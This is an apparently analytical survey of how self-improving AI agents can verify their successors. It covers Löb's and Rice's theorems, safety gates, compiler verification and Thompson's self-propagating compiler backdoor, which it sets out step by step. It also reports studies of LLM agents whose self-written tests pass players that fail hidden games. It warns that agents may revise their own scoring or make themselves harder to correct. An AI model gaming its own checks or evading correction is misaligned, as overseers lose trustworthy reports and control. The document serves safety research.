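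The chain has to stop somewhere, and in practice it stops with people. Any proof they have that ordinary mathematics is sound relies on further mathematics. They trust it because the axioms seem plausible and nobody has found a contradiction in a long time. Löb's theorem therefore shows that some of an agent's confidence in its successors has to come from a source other than its own proofs. The agent's makers may be able to supply that confidence once, at the start, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent needs another machine to check it.

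This suggests that A1 could enforce the rules without any verifier. A1 can prove from A0's code alone that A0 acts only on proofs in T and will hand over only to agents that do the same. A1 could approve A0 on that basis, without proving that A0's actions will achieve the goal. If T's theorems are true, the line of agents is exactly as safe as it would be with the outside verifier.

This is a good answer for an agent whose logic never has to change, but A1 would then choose successors by whether they follow the rules, regardless of the consequences. It would reject a successor that used a better proof system, one that corrected a false axiom about when aisles close, and one that was safe for reasons other than following the rules. If its makers let it change the rules whenever it finds better ones, it needs a way to judge what would happen under the new rules, which again requires something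 like line 2.

### Does the trouble come from insisting on proof?

People trust their colleagues and their own future judgment without proof, and an agent that did the same might never face the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares agreed that proof is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world. They defended it as a starting point because logic suits claims about source code, and because an agent that wants to be extremely confident in a rewrite will probably use some form of it.

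They also expected similar trouble in systems that don't use proofs. The button argument supports this, since it only requires an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. The probabilistic system supports it too, though its designers meant it to trust itself almost completely. But an agent that thought there was even a 5% chance that its successors would never press the button would press it today.

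But an agent that always doubted its next successor a little would have good reason to stop long before a billion rewrites, because the risks from each rewrite add up. Although doubt protects the agent from procrastinating, it doesn't provide the very high confidence that made proof attractive.

Schmidhuber suggested a probabilistic version of his machine for unreliable hardware, in which statements are true with a certain probability. This avoids some contradictions, because an unexpected observation no longer has to conflict with a prediction. But if the machine still proves its statements about probabilities in a fixed proof system, Löb's theorem still applies to that system.

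The 2025 results of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport on agents that maximise expected utility are still sketches, and a generator that hides evidence can mislead such agents. So it is unclear whether an agent without proofs can be confident enough to rewrite itself a billion times.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues for requiring more proofs from programs that can inspect and modify themselves. It is hard to establish anything about such a program before running it, because in some languages a modification can change what the rest of the code means. Amin argues that if every modification had to carry a proof, it would be possible to prove properties of the whole system, and that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. If the program that checks these proofs never changes, nobody has to guarantee in advance that what later versions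 prove will be correct, because the checker examines each proof when the modification arrives.

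## What a fixed checker can and cannot accept

Later generations cannot corrupt a proof checker that never changes, but the range of things it can accept never grows either, so there will always be some good successors it cannot accept. How much an agent loses this way depends on what the checker examines.

### No checker can judge every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs do, regardless of how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can tell for every program whether it behaves that way.

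For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given planner ever returns a route through a closed aisle. Someone could take any program and write a planner that runs it to the end, then returns such a route. This planner is unsafe if the program stops and harmless if the program runs forever, because then it never returns a route. Checking the planner would therefore show whether the program stops, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

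The usual reply is that an agent can restrict itself to programs it understands. With closed aisles, the agent loses almost nothing by doing this. It can add a few lines to any planner, however obscure, that check the planned route against the list of closed aisles and keep the robot in its dock if the route uses one. The combined program is provably safe, and if the original planner was safe, the robot takes the same routes as before.

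That trick doesn't work for every property. If the checker must verify that a planner always returns a route eventually, a time limit would guarantee an answer, but it would also change what a slow planner does. For any fixed, sound proof system, some functions can be computed on every input, but only by programs that the system can't prove always finish. The checker then rejects every program that computes such a function, so rewriting the program doesn't help. The usual examples are functions that grow extremely fast, so this limit is unlikely to matter in a warehouse.

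### A successor that depends on the verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent that checks its successors. In the paper's model, the agent and its proposed successor are both programs, and each has a true score that may be impossible to compute. The checker examines both programs and must always finish with a verdict. It should accept the successor if and only if the successor's score is higher than the agent's.

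No checker can accept every successor that improves on the current planner and reject every one that doesn't. Suppose the current planner is useless, and the generator proposes a successor that contains a copy of the checker. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about self-referential programs, the successor can also use its own source code. When it starts, it runs the checker on itself, then behaves as uselessly as the current planner if the checker accepts it and like an excellent planner if the checker rejects it. The checker therefore either accepts a useless successor or rejects an excellent one.

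Moser and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, under which the checker only had to pick out one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contained any. The checker could also read the generator's code. This is impossible too. The generator can list one new planner followed by endless copies of the old one. The new planner computes which proposal the checker will pick, and is good only if the checker does not pick it.

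Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a checker flips coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. Running it on every possible sequence of flips and taking the majority verdict would give a checker with no errors, and no such checker exists. Hiding the checker prevents the generator from deliberately writing a successor that the checker misjudges, but such a successor still exists. The generator may also learn to predict the checker from its verdicts. If the checker remembers earlier proposals, then for each state its memory can be in, there is some successor it misjudges.

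The theorems don't apply to a checker that consults a person, because such a checker isn't a program in this model. That leaves open how well people would do.

### How much this rules out in practice

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and that neither of their theorems makes self-improvement impossible. Rejecting the troublesome successor also loses little, because the excellent planner inside it would work just as well without the code that consults the checker, and a generator could propose that planner alone. In the second theorem, the checker fails because the generator never proposes the planner without that code, which is a good reason to replace the generator.

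According to Moser and colleagues, a fixed proof checker misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a successor is better, the agent may have to prove that the old program never succeeds, and sometimes it never succeeds because it runs forever. No sound proof system can prove that a program runs forever in every case where it does. But we can't infer the value of the missed improvements from their number.

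Practical checkers also have time limits, which restore the guarantees. Suppose the checker considers a fixed number of proposed planners, limits the generator's time to write each one, and scores planners by what they do within T steps. It can run all the proposals and return the first that scores higher than the old planner. The self-referring planner is no longer a problem, because it would need more than T steps to run the whole checker inside itself and would therefore score zero. The limits can vary, as long as the checker can calculate them in advance.

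The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of programs whose measured score rises at every replacement while their true score falls. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the first planner solves them all, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each successor solves one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. After ten replacements, the measured score is up from 0 to 10 and the true score is down from 20 to 10. Comparing each successor with the original prevents some kinds of drift, but not this one, because the original's measured score is 0.

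An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline. But if the robot needs its routes within the usual limit, its useful performance hasn't declined, because the slower answers were never any use.

### Finding solutions faster or accepting more of them

A self-improving agent may begin to solve more problems because it finds acceptable solutions more often, or because its rules now allow solutions they used to exclude. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates the two because a benchmark score can rise in the same way in both.

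Lu's experiment used small programs that combine 4 or 8 true-or-false inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one value is left. Each step uses AND, OR or XOR (which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true). Every program starts with only ANDs, and a search procedure has to change the operators until the program gives the right output for every combination of inputs. The checker tries every combination, so it never makes a mistake.

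One set of rules lets the procedure change only the bottom row of operators, and a wider set lets it change them all. Lu compared two procedures. The blind one submits candidates to the checker in a fixed order. The guided one uses the same order but remembers every input on which a candidate failed, and skips later candidates that would fail on it too. Running both on every reachable target, in 16 different orders, took 36,864 paired runs:

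| Inputs | Operators it may change | Targets within reach | Average checks, blind | Average checks, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bottom row | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Bottom row | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

Guidance reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10 in the largest case, but it didn't make any new targets reachable. The guided and unguided procedures eventually find the same solution. Computing time also falls less sharply than the check counts in the table, because the guided procedure still has to examine the candidates it skips.

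The wider rules allow solutions that no amount of searching under the narrower rules could find. For example, one target is true if the first half of the inputs are all true or the second half are. Suppose the first half are all true and the second half all false. AND, OR and XOR all turn two false values into false, so the second half of the program outputs false whatever its operators are. The narrower rules keep AND at the top, so the whole program outputs false when it should output true. The wider rules allow the top operator to be changed to OR, which solves the problem.

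Lu's general conclusion is nearly true by definition: a successor can solve a task that was out of reach only if it accepts something the old checker would have refused or uses something the old rules didn't allow. Moving a test from the rules into the checker doesn't change this.

Widening the rules gives the procedure more to search through. With 8 inputs and the narrower rules, 100 blind checks are enough to find any of the 81 reachable targets. With the wider rules, 100 checks in random order would find a given target only about one time in 22.

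The checker stayed the same throughout Lu's experiment, and only the rules about editing changed. So a fixed checker that judges results can leave successors much freedom in their methods. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working system in which agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems, but only Lean, an established program that checks mathematical proofs, decides whether they have proved one. The agents start with a single attempt at each proof and no way to repair a failure, and they can develop better strategies without anyone having to certify them.

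### When the checker itself has to change

A fixed checker seriously limits improvement when its standard is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the warehouse installs a lift, but the checker cannot represent routes that use it. The checker will reject every planner that sends the robot upstairs, even if the route is safe and fast, until somebody replaces the checker.

The old checker can approve a new one given a proof that everything the new one accepts is good. For proof checkers, this doesn't widen what the agent can ultimately justify, because whenever the new checker accepts a successor, the agent could instead have given the old one that same proof and a record of the new checker's calculation. The new checker may be much faster, which is valuable, but like Lu's guided search it only makes it easier to find what the old checker could already accept. To accept something the old checker never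 could, the new one needs an assumption that the old one lacks, and someone has to vouch for that assumption. Because of Löb's theorem, the old checker can't even approve, on the basis of such a proof, every replacement that uses its own proof system.

Checkers that rely on tests can improve by correcting their mistakes. *OpenComputer* (2026), a system for testing AI agents that use software, lets its checkers revise themselves. On 450 simple tasks, the checkers disagreed with a reference evaluation 159 times and were wrong in 76 of those cases. The system repaired 68 of the 76 errors within three rounds, and the checkers' agreement with human judges rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. But it found errors only where the checkers and the reference disagreed, so any mistake common to both would have gone undetected.

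Other systems with revisable checkers also depend on something outside the checker. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews several and finds that each validates its improved checkers against an external benchmark, a formal verifier, known correct answers or human judgment. In one of them, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, each learned checker stays fixed for a period, and a challenger can replace it only after performing well enough on held-out examples with known answers. This lets the checker improve while the examples prevent it from drifting. But the examples can't correct their own mistakes or settle cases unlike any of them.

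Without an outside standard, an agent could appear to improve just by changing how it scores itself. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that when self-improvement also revises the evaluation criteria, higher scores may only reflect a change in what they measure. For example, a new warehouse checker might stop counting near misses, which would make every later planner look safer. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that an agent able to change which edits it accepts may keep performing well while making itself harder to correct later.

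The complexity of the successors may need a fixed limit too. A large enough planner could pass the tests by memorising the thousand stored maps and still do badly on all others. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying agent can keep a guarantee of learning from any kind of examples only if there is a fixed cap on the complexity of everything it could become. The paper proposes a safeguard that accepts a successor only if it wins by a clear margin on validation tests and stays under the cap. The safeguard would therefore reject a useful successor that exceeded the cap.

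### Can useful changes continue forever at a bounded total risk?

The total risk stays finite if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough, but a checker that reduces the risk by becoming stricter may end up refusing almost everything. Let αₙ and βₙ be its chances of passing a bad and a good successor at step n. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked when a checker can satisfy both of these conditions:

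Σ αₙ < ∞ and Σ βₙ = ∞

The first keeps the total risk finite. The second lets useful changes continue without end, provided the generator keeps proposing good ones.

Suppose the checker judges successors by measured features, and any combination of features found in a good successor could also occur in a bad one. Scrivens shows that βₙ is then at most C·αₙ^γ, where C is a constant and γ is less than 1. If αₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, such as 1/n², a suitable choice of γ makes the sum of βₙ finite, so the checker eventually stops accepting anything.

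In one of Scrivens's examples, the checker relies on a single measurement, which follows one bell curve for good successors and another for bad ones, with centres one standard deviation apart. If the checker may accept on average only one in a million bad successors, its threshold must be so high that it accepts at most 87 in a million good ones.

The result has exceptions. If αₙ shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n(ln n)²), its sum is still finite, and Scrivens concedes that the best possible checker may then satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the checker's evidence doesn't improve over time. The warehouse program could improve its evidence by adding independent checkers, which could keep its total risk near 1%. Even at the billionth step, the nine checkers it would need would together pass 39% of good planners, so useful changes could continue.

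Scrivens's own solution is a checker that never accepts a bad successor. It starts with a neural network shown to be safe by some margin, and calculates how far the network's settings can change before its behaviour could use up that margin. It accepts any network within that distance of the original. This test also sorts successors into good and bad by a simple measurement, but the theorem's assumption of overlap doesn't hold because no bad successors lie within the distance.

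In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens compared this distance test with 18 learned classifiers on a network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. The classifiers did badly; one passed 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, and another, retrained as it went along, rejected everything after step 42. The distance test passed all 500 changes it received, with no false acceptances.

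But those 500 changes were tiny and stayed in a region close to the original network, and Scrivens counted every safe change as useful. A deliberate search for improvements within such a region raised performance by only about 3%. To go further, the agent has to measure the safety margin again at its new position and draw a new region around it. Scrivens did this ten times with a simulated arm and got larger gains. Each move requires another resource-intensive safety check, and the guarantee covers only the situations included in that check.

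Another approach is to test each successor on fresh examples. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful with a statistical test that compares the successor with the current agent. The successors can't alter the test. If the k-th attempt has at most a δ/(k(k + 1)) chance of accepting a successor that is no better, the chance of ever accepting one is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the first attempt can have an error rate of up to 2.5%, and the tenth up to about 0.045%.

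Wu and colleagues tried this on 2,000 simulated runs of a program that adjusts its own settings for numerical calculations. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the shrinking error rates, none did, but the agent needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a constant 5% error rate also prevented all the bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons, but it has no guarantee for an unlimited series.

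Wu and colleagues prove that this kind of testing must eventually stop accepting changes if every attempt can use only a fixed number of yes-or-no comparisons. The solution is to use more comparisons as the error rates shrink. By their formula, about 3,700 comparisons at the tenth attempt are enough for a 90% chance of accepting an improvement of 0.1, on a score between 0 and 1. That number grows very slowly, to about 9,900 at the millionth attempt and 13,400 at the billionth.

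The fixed score is a bigger problem. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.1 at most ten times, so an endless series of improvements must get smaller and smaller. If the thousandth attempt would raise the score by one millionth, the same formula gives about 60 trillion comparisons, though a more efficient test might need fewer. Switching to a harder score would give the agent more room for improvement, but it would also change the checker, and the guarantee for the old score doesn't show that the new one measures the right thing.

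## Verifying the generator once or checking every output: the case of compilers

Compiler engineers also have to choose between trusting a generator and checking its output, but their standard of correctness stays the same from one version to the next. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into processor instructions, which must do what the source code specifies. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version builds the next, much as an agent builds its successor. The warehouse robot also depends on a compiler, and if the compiler mistranslates a flawless planner, the robot can still drive down a closed aisle.

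### One proof for every output

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presented CompCert, which translates a large subset of the C language into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor popular in aircraft. Write Comp(S) = OK(C) if the compiler turns the source program S into machine code C, and S ≈ C if C behaves as S prescribes. A compiler is verified if it comes with a formal proof that, for all S and C:

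If Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C.

"Behaves" covers everything a user could observe, such as the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops. The guarantee applies only to source programs that never do anything undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. The compiler may also report an error and produce nothing.

CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes, each with its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. The proofs usually match every step of the program before the pass with steps afterward that have the same visible effects. If the two versions start in matching states, and every step leads to matching states again, they behave the same for as long as they run. Since each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so do all 14 together.

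Writing CompCert and proving it correct took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a tool for writing programs and proofs about them. Only 14% of those lines define the compiler, while 76% prove it correct. Once the proof exists, users can compile any number of programs without checking the results. On a small set of benchmarks, CompCert's programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used free compiler, with its optimisations turned on. That slowdown is modest for makers of safety-critical software, who often turn off all optimisation and review the machine code by hand.

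Leroy listed what users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of C and of the PowerPC's instructions
- the unverified parts of CompCert, such as the one that reads in the source code
- the ordinary software that turns the verified compiler into an executable program
- Coq itself.

He worried least about Coq, because it uses generate-and-check. However a user arrives at a proof, a small program inside Coq checks it again.

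### Checking each translation

In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected that even a minor change to a verified compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving it. They proposed leaving the compiler unverified and checking each translation instead. A program called the analyzer compares the source code with the compiler's output and produces either a proof that they match or an example where they behave differently. A much simpler program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the analyzer.

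Their example is a program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another. It was written in SIGNAL, a language for control systems, in which each step of the countdown happens all at once. The compiled C version takes several instructions per step, so its variables often don't match those of the original. The analyzer therefore compares the two programs at only one point in the C program's loop, where they should agree. It shows that if the programs agree there on one pass through the loop, they will also agree on the next.

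It could find that point automatically because this compiler always arranges its loops in the same way. Pnueli and colleagues accepted that a validator has to suit the particular compiler. The validator may still work after a small change to the compiler, but if the compiler starts arranging its output in a new way, the validator could reject correct translations until someone updates it.

Optimisation can also cause false rejections. The more a compiler rearranges a program, the harder it is to match the output with the source, and a validator that can't match them has to reject the translation even if it is correct. The user then gets no program. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of university slides, notes that users have to hope this seldom happens.

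A validator can have bugs too, so it makes sense to verify it. Leroy pointed out that if an untrusted compiler is combined with a verified validator, and only the translations that pass are released, the combination is a verified compiler by the definition above. The choice between the two methods then depends on whether the compiler or the validator is easier to prove correct.

CompCert uses both approaches. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, and the compiler must decide which values to keep in them. Two values that the program needs at the same time can't share a register. Finding a good assignment is hard, but checking one is easy because the checker only has to confirm that each pair of conflicting values is stored in different places. CompCert therefore uses an unverified program to find the assignment and a verified one to check it. If the check fails, compilation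 stops.

### Checks that work for any producer

A translation validator may still depend on how a compiler arranges its output. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan removed this kind of dependence in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checkers decide whether a program's answer to a particular question is right. The checker can run the program on other questions, but it never looks at its code. Apart from those extra runs, the checker must take substantially less time than solving the problem would, so it can't repeat the original calculation along with any mistakes in the method.

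Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication, from the 1970s, is a simple example of such a check. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To test whether the answer C is right, the checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Twenty tests therefore miss a wrong answer less than once in a million times, and together they take about 6% as many multiplications as computing the product by the usual method.

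That bound holds for every wrong answer, regardless of what produced it. By contrast, the warehouse checker's 1% false acceptance rate was an average over one generator's bad planners, and the rate could be much higher for a different generator. For the bound to hold, the producer must commit to its answer before the checker picks the random numbers, because if it knew them in advance, it could construct a wrong answer that passes.

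In George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), a program's producer has the difficult job of proving that the program is safe. The user first publishes a safety rule, such as a ban on reading other programs' memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the user's computer checks that the proof is valid and applies to this program. If someone tampers with the program on the way, it will pass the check only if it still obeys the rule. Amin's proposal that every self-modification carry a proof would treat a successor the same way.

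A proof that a program obeys a published rule covers only that rule. A planner that always returns an empty route could come with a valid proof that it never enters a closed aisle. A translation validator would catch that fault if the source code called for real routes, because it compares everything the compiled program does with what the source code specifies.

| Method | What people must trust | Extra work for each program | If the generator changes |
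|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | The proof checker, the language definitions and any unverified parts | None | Someone must redo the affected proofs |
| Translation validation | The validator and the language definitions | Comparing source and output, which may fail | The validator may need changes too |
| Proof-carrying code | The proof checker and the safety rule | Finding a proof and checking it | The checker stays the same, but the new generator must supply proofs |
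| Program checker | The checker and its random numbers | A relatively quick calculation | The checker stays the same |

The last column matters most for a self-improving agent, because its generator may change at every generation. A proof that took three person-years is worthwhile for a compiler that people will use for decades, but it would not be for a generator that replaces itself every minute, unless most of the proof carried over to the replacement.

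### What 325 compiler bugs showed

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested both verified and ordinary compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums they printed. If one version's checksum differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

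Comparing compilers on random programs only works if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effects it leaves undefined, and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. If compilers disagreed over any of these, that would not show that one of them had a bug. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it, discards unsafe fragments and adds safety checks to the rest.

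In three years, the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, another major compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert did much better, and its wrong translations came from parts Leroy had already listed as needing trust. Six of the bugs were in the unverified part that prepares the source code. One made a comparison return 0 when it should have returned 1, because −1 was the smaller number. Two more came from the formal definition of the PowerPC, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside one kind of instruction. The proof was valid for a processor without that limit. The next tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers.

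All the other compilers had bugs in the middle passes, which optimise the program. Yang and colleagues found none there in CompCert, and after about six years of processor time they could not make its latest development version mistranslate anything. This is strong evidence for verification, although the tests didn't cover all of C. For example, Csmith didn't generate programs with fractional numbers or recursion. The tests also revealed that one of the proof's assumptions was false, which the proof itself couldn't do.

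Updating an unverified compiler can make it less reliable. When the group ran a million random programs through successive versions of LLVM, the rate of wrong translations rose from 0.17% in version 2.2 to 7.5% in version 2.4. By version 2.8, it had fallen to 0.0002%. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so Csmith's programs were no longer an independent test, and LLVM may have improved less on other kinds of program.

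The group never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. They contrasted this with the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and suggested that compilers fail in different ways because most of their bugs are in passes that work on an internal form of the program, which varies greatly between compilers. The two findings aren't fully comparable, however, because Knight and Leveson also counted cases where programs failed on the same input but gave different wrong answers.

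### A fault that leaves no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that reading source code can fail completely as a way to inspect a compiler's successor. Thompson began with a harmless example. C programs use short codes for characters that don't print, such as \n for a new line. To add the code \v for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler can translate \v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with \v itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

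A malicious programmer can pass on something worse in the same way:

1. The programmer changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the program that checks passwords, and translates it into a version that also accepts a secret password.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. The programmer therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the result.
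3. The programmer compiles the altered source once, installs the result and deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler turns it into another compromised compiler, and the same happens with every later version that the compromised compiler recognises. A checker that reads only source code would approve all of them.

Thompson did build this compiler, though he never released it outside his organisation. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Some colleagues noticed the growth, a clue that a more careful attacker wouldn't have left, and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke. Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what they had found.

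### Comparing with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such hidden faults from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be what results when it compiles its own source code. The test goes as follows:

1. Compile that source code with a second compiler from somewhere else. The result will contain different instructions from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate differently. But it should behave as the source code says.
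2. Use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is honest, both are now following the same translation rules on the same source, so they should produce identical output.
3. Compare the new output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The suspect compiler faithfully represents its source if the two files match, the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden changes, and the source describes a deterministic compiler. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler.

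The second compiler is better used for the test than as a replacement for the first. It may be slow or able to compile only a few programs, which doesn't matter for the test. More importantly, if people used it for everything, an attacker would have to corrupt only that compiler, whereas beating the test requires corrupting both. The defender can also choose the second compiler after the attack has taken place.

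This use of a checker with a different origin is less vulnerable to shared mistakes than a panel of similar programs. Two programmers can easily misunderstand the same difficult requirement, but two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying trap by accident. Someone could still corrupt both deliberately, especially if the compilers share components. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building an operating system from scratch, produced identical copies of it on three systems with three versions of GCC, and later with another compiler. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems were so similar.

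A match also doesn't show that the source code is any good. People still have to read it, and the test only ensures that it accurately describes the program they run. The test would help with an agent's successors only as long as someone could understand their source code.

### A compiler that compiles itself inside a proof

CompCert's proof doesn't protect it from Thompson's attack, because an unverified compiler turns its verified source code into an executable program. *CakeML: A Verified Implementation of ML* (Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues, 2014) presents a compiler that closes this gap. CakeML compiles a version of the programming language ML, and its developers proved it correct in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs.

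They then had HOL4 work out by logical deduction what CakeML produces when it compiles its own source code. This gave them machine code and a theorem that the code correctly implements the compiler. No outside compiler is involved in the translation, so none can introduce a hidden change. People still have to trust HOL4, the computer it runs on and the formal description of the processor.

This is about as close as working software comes to an agent that builds a successor it can trust, but the guarantee covers only the translation from source code to machine code. If the developers write a new version of CakeML with a faulty optimisation, the old version will translate it faithfully, fault included. To show that the new version is also a correct compiler, the developers have to extend the proof, and HOL4 has to check it. Across generations, CakeML is therefore an example of generate-and-check,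 with people as the generator and HOL4 as the checker.

It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, since a compiler translates programs and doesn't act on its own proofs. An agent that reasons about its successors' reasoning needs something more. Kumar, one of CakeML's creators, worked on this problem with Fallenstein. Their method for trusting proofs from an inner copy of HOL is, like CakeML, built in HOL4. In principle, a compiler like CakeML could guarantee that a successor runs as its source code specifies, and Fallenstein and Kumar's method could help justify relying on what the successor proves.

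### Where the comparison breaks down

All these methods benefit from a clear standard. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as complicated programs with a simple specification: if compilation succeeds, the result must do what the source program prescribes. Stating that specification exactly still takes work. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told the European software conference group ETAPS that one of the first challenges was to define realistically what C programs mean. Such a definition can easily omit something, as the two bugs from CompCert's description of the PowerPC show.

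Some self-modifications have an equally clear standard. If the warehouse program is changed only to calculate the same routes faster, the new planner can be checked against the old one, as compiled code is checked against its source. A ban on using closed aisles is also precise enough for proof-carrying code, provided the list of closed aisles is right.

But a self-improving agent usually wants a successor that makes better decisions, which means different ones. A validator that required a new planner to return the same routes as the old one would reject any planner that found a shorter route. The engineers could instead require each route to avoid closed aisles and be at most as long as the old one. Then they would have to specify every other property of the old routes that they wanted to keep, such as a safe distance between the robot and people, because the validator would no longer guarantee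 any property they left out.

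## What experiments with self-improving programs show

Researchers have built programs that try to rewrite themselves into better decision-makers. In most of them, a language model rewrites some code or instructions, and test results determine which versions are kept, because nobody can fully specify what "better" means. How far anyone can trust the outcome depends on who writes the tests and whether the program can change them.

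### When the agent writes its own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that control both a program and its tests. Each agent was a language model that began with a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a few tests, and rewrote both over ten rounds. The researchers separately ran each program in games that the agent never saw. These games had small changes, such as a chance of repeating the program's previous move instead of making the new one.

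In one experiment, seven models each produced a player for each of five games. All 35 final players scored at least 70% on the models' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden games. GPT-5.5's players all got perfect scores on its own tests, but in the hidden games its Pong player lost every point and its Seaquest player scored 0, compared with about 68 for random play.

Some agents never found a useful strategy and wrote tests too easy to reveal the failure. Others found one and then overwrote it. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's player for the game Breakout reached 17.6 points in the hidden games, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout. An agent can fail in these ways without cheating. If it assumes, for example, that every move takes effect, its player and its tests will both rely on that assumption.

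Guo and colleagues concluded that weaker models tend to overwrite good strategies, while stronger ones are more stable but still test under the wrong conditions. Their figures support the claim about testing better than the claim about stability. In one set of Breakout runs, GPT-5.5's last version scored an average of 9.5 points lower than its best. MiniMax-M2.7 dropped only 2.3 points, but its best versions averaged less than 4, so its score had little room to fall. These results are no reason to trust a more capable agent's own tests more.

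### A test the agent cannot see

The proposed remedy, called SEAL, lets the agent keep its tests but doesn't let them decide. After each round, a fixed program that the agent can't read or change runs the old and new players on another set of hidden games. If b is the old player's average score and c is the new one's, the new player is accepted when:

c ≥ b − δ

Here δ is a small allowance for chance differences. If the new player fails, the old player and the old tests are restored. The agent learns only whether its proposal passed. The researchers measured the final result on games that this audit didn't use.

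They compared SEAL with several other rules on Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human reference score is 30.5. Averaging their results over six models gives:

| Rule for accepting a new player | Average score in hidden games |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The player must beat a trivial one | 6.1 |
| The agent's own tests decide, and rejected versions are undone | 9.6 (five models) |
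| Hidden audit (SEAL) | 21.5 |
| Hidden audit, but the agent sees the scores | 15.4 |

Making the agents' tests stricter didn't help, because the tests still covered the wrong conditions. Showing agents the audit's scores removed about half of the audit's benefit.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each model had only three runs and the results varied a lot. One model's runs with the hidden audit spanned 52 points. In a smaller comparison of four models, Guo and colleagues gave every method the same number of proposals. The average was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided, and 15.4 with the audit. Most of the improvement in this comparison came from being able to reject a new version and go back, even when the agent's own tests decided. This weakens their conclusion that a check outside the agent's control is necessary.

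The audit also helped in three other games. Results were better in nine of twelve comparisons, equal in two and slightly worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where two models never produced a player that could win points, so the audit had no good strategy to protect.

It also made mistakes. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted two early players and rejected the next 19. The second player scored higher than the first in the audit, 14.2 against 12.7, but lower in the final test, 13.8 against 17.6. The agent therefore kept the worse player for the rest of the run.

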